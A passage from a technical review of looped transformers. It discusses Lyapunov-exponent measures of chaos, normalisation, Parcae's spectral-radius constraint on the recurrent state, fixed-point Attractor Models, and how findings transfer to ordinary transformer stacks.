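They also show that normalisation can offset growth caused by rotation. With a step size of 1, the quarter turn from the first section lengthens vectors by a factor of √2 per step. Normalisation divides by the same √2, so states rotate at constant length and the differences between them stay the same size. Their proof requires all rotations to have the same speed. If one plane has a speed of 1 and another a speed of 2, a state in the first plane still grows by a factor of √2 before normalisation, but a perturbation in the second grows by √5. Normalisation divides both by √2, so the perturbation grows by a factor of about 1.58 per step and the state is unstable.

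In their Sudoku experiments, only models with Lyapunov exponents near zero reached high accuracy, and the best models had slightly positive exponents, about 0.1. They conclude that attention loops work best near the boundary between convergence and chaos. But they trained the unnormalised and energy-based comparison models for just one epoch instead of the standard 100, because full training was unstable. The shorter training could explain much of the difference in accuracy. The exponents also come from 16 passes on one randomly chosen example.

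Their 96-million-parameter language model had a largest exponent of 0.196 ± 0.016. At that rate, the most sensitive perturbation grows by 22% per pass and 23-fold over 16 passes. The model's validation loss on the small BabyLM dataset was 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. But GPT-2 had overfitted badly, with a training loss of 1.49, so it is a weak baseline.

A longer run provides better evidence for chaos. After 128 passes, they added a small perturbation to the state of one of their attention loops and followed the original and perturbed states for another 10,000 passes. The distance between them grew exponentially. Ouro still needs this type of test.

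They also compared two training penalties. The energy-based one pushes the combined value and output matrices towards symmetry, one of the conditions under which the loop would steadily lower an energy. The spectral one pushes the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards 1. Training used Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, and the harder test puzzles had 17 to 34. Compared with no regularisation, the spectral penalty raised accuracy and the energy-based penalty lowered it.

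The energy-based version also forced the matrices to be orthogonal, which lowered accuracy even with the penalty switched off. Accuracy fell further as the penalty grew stronger, so symmetry seems to hurt accuracy, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

The unregularised attention loop had a slightly positive exponent, yet its accuracy kept improving when the model ran for more than its 16 training passes. These results are compatible because the digits the model reads out can stay correct while the underlying state keeps moving.

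### Building stability into the loop

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, tried to prevent instability by design. They write each pass as

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Be + N(h(t), e),

where N is everything that attention and the MLPs add. Without N, the loop converges if the spectral radius of A is below one. Adding the input directly to the state corresponds to A = I, with a radius of exactly one, and a learned adapter leaves the radius unconstrained. Parcae uses a diagonal A with entries exp(−Δeᵃ), where a and the step size Δ are learned. For positive Δ, these lie between 0 and 1 whatever a is.

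The condition on A does not determine whether the full loop converges, because the Jacobian at a fixed point is A + N′. In one dimension, A = 0.5 and N′ = 0.8 give 1.3, which is unstable, while A = 1 and N′ = −0.3 give 0.7, which is stable. In a pre-norm loop, the condition does prevent the state from growing without limit, because the sublayers receive normalised inputs and so N is bounded. For example, if Be + N never exceeds length 10 and A at least halves the length of every vector, any state longer than 20 shrinks at the next step. The state could still cycle or move chaotically below that length.

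The constraint made training much more robust to the learning rate. Of five learning rates tested, a baseline loop converged only at the lowest, a version that normalised the running state converged at the lowest two, and Parcae converged at all five. The runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of at least one. Constraining A alone also stopped a 140-million-parameter loop from diverging, which is more convincing evidence because an unstable run might itself push A upwards. Keeping the state bounded did not by itself make this model usable at every depth, since its validation loss was 2.97 with eight passes but 8.99 with one. Varying the number of passes within each batch reduced the one-pass loss to 3.38.

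Parcae also achieved up to 6.3% lower perplexity than earlier looped models, and at 1.3 billion parameters it scored 2.99 points higher than an ordinary transformer on the Core benchmarks. Parcae and the ordinary transformer had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but Parcae used more computation. Repeating the middle third of the layers eight times makes a forward pass about 3.3 times as long.

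Blayney and colleagues replaced Parcae's A with a single number ρ and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 passes. At ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose beyond the training depth. At ρ = 0.25, perplexity stayed steady beyond that depth. They present this comparison as isolating the effect of stability, but ρ also controls how much of the earlier state is kept. Over four passes, the direct path preserves all of a state at ρ = 1 but only 0.4% of it at ρ = 0.25.

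The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* solve for the fixed point directly instead of running a set number of passes, and they obtain gradients from the fixed-point equation. For h = 0.5h + e, differentiating both sides with respect to e gives dh/de = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. This method doesn't need to store the intermediate states, so training memory does not grow with the number of iterations.

### What carries over to ordinary stacks

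The layers in a loop often divide their work much as those in an ordinary stack do. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and correlated this profile with that of an ordinary control model. The correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Parcae is stronger evidence than retrofitted Llama because it started from random weights, whereas retrofitted Llama inherited its layers from an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's result to its repeated normalisation, which prevents massive activations from forming.

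The formulas for a single sublayer's Jacobian and the definition of finite-time exponents apply to both looped and standard transformers, but the exponents' values are not directly comparable. Farid measured whole-stack exponents of about 0.6 to 1.1 in Pythia. These are rates per layer over 6 or 12 layers, and they include the growth of the hidden state. Ouro's exponents are rates per pass, and normalisation restores the state to a similar length after every pass. A larger exponent in Pythia therefore does not mean that it is more chaotic than Ouro.

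Stability conditions for a repeated block do not carry over to ordinary transformers. Part of an ordinary model can be looped, but in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that simply reapplying a block from the middle of a frozen model usually degrades performance. Even if such a block had a stable fixed point, the original model's hidden states need not approach it, because they pass through the block only once before going through different layers.
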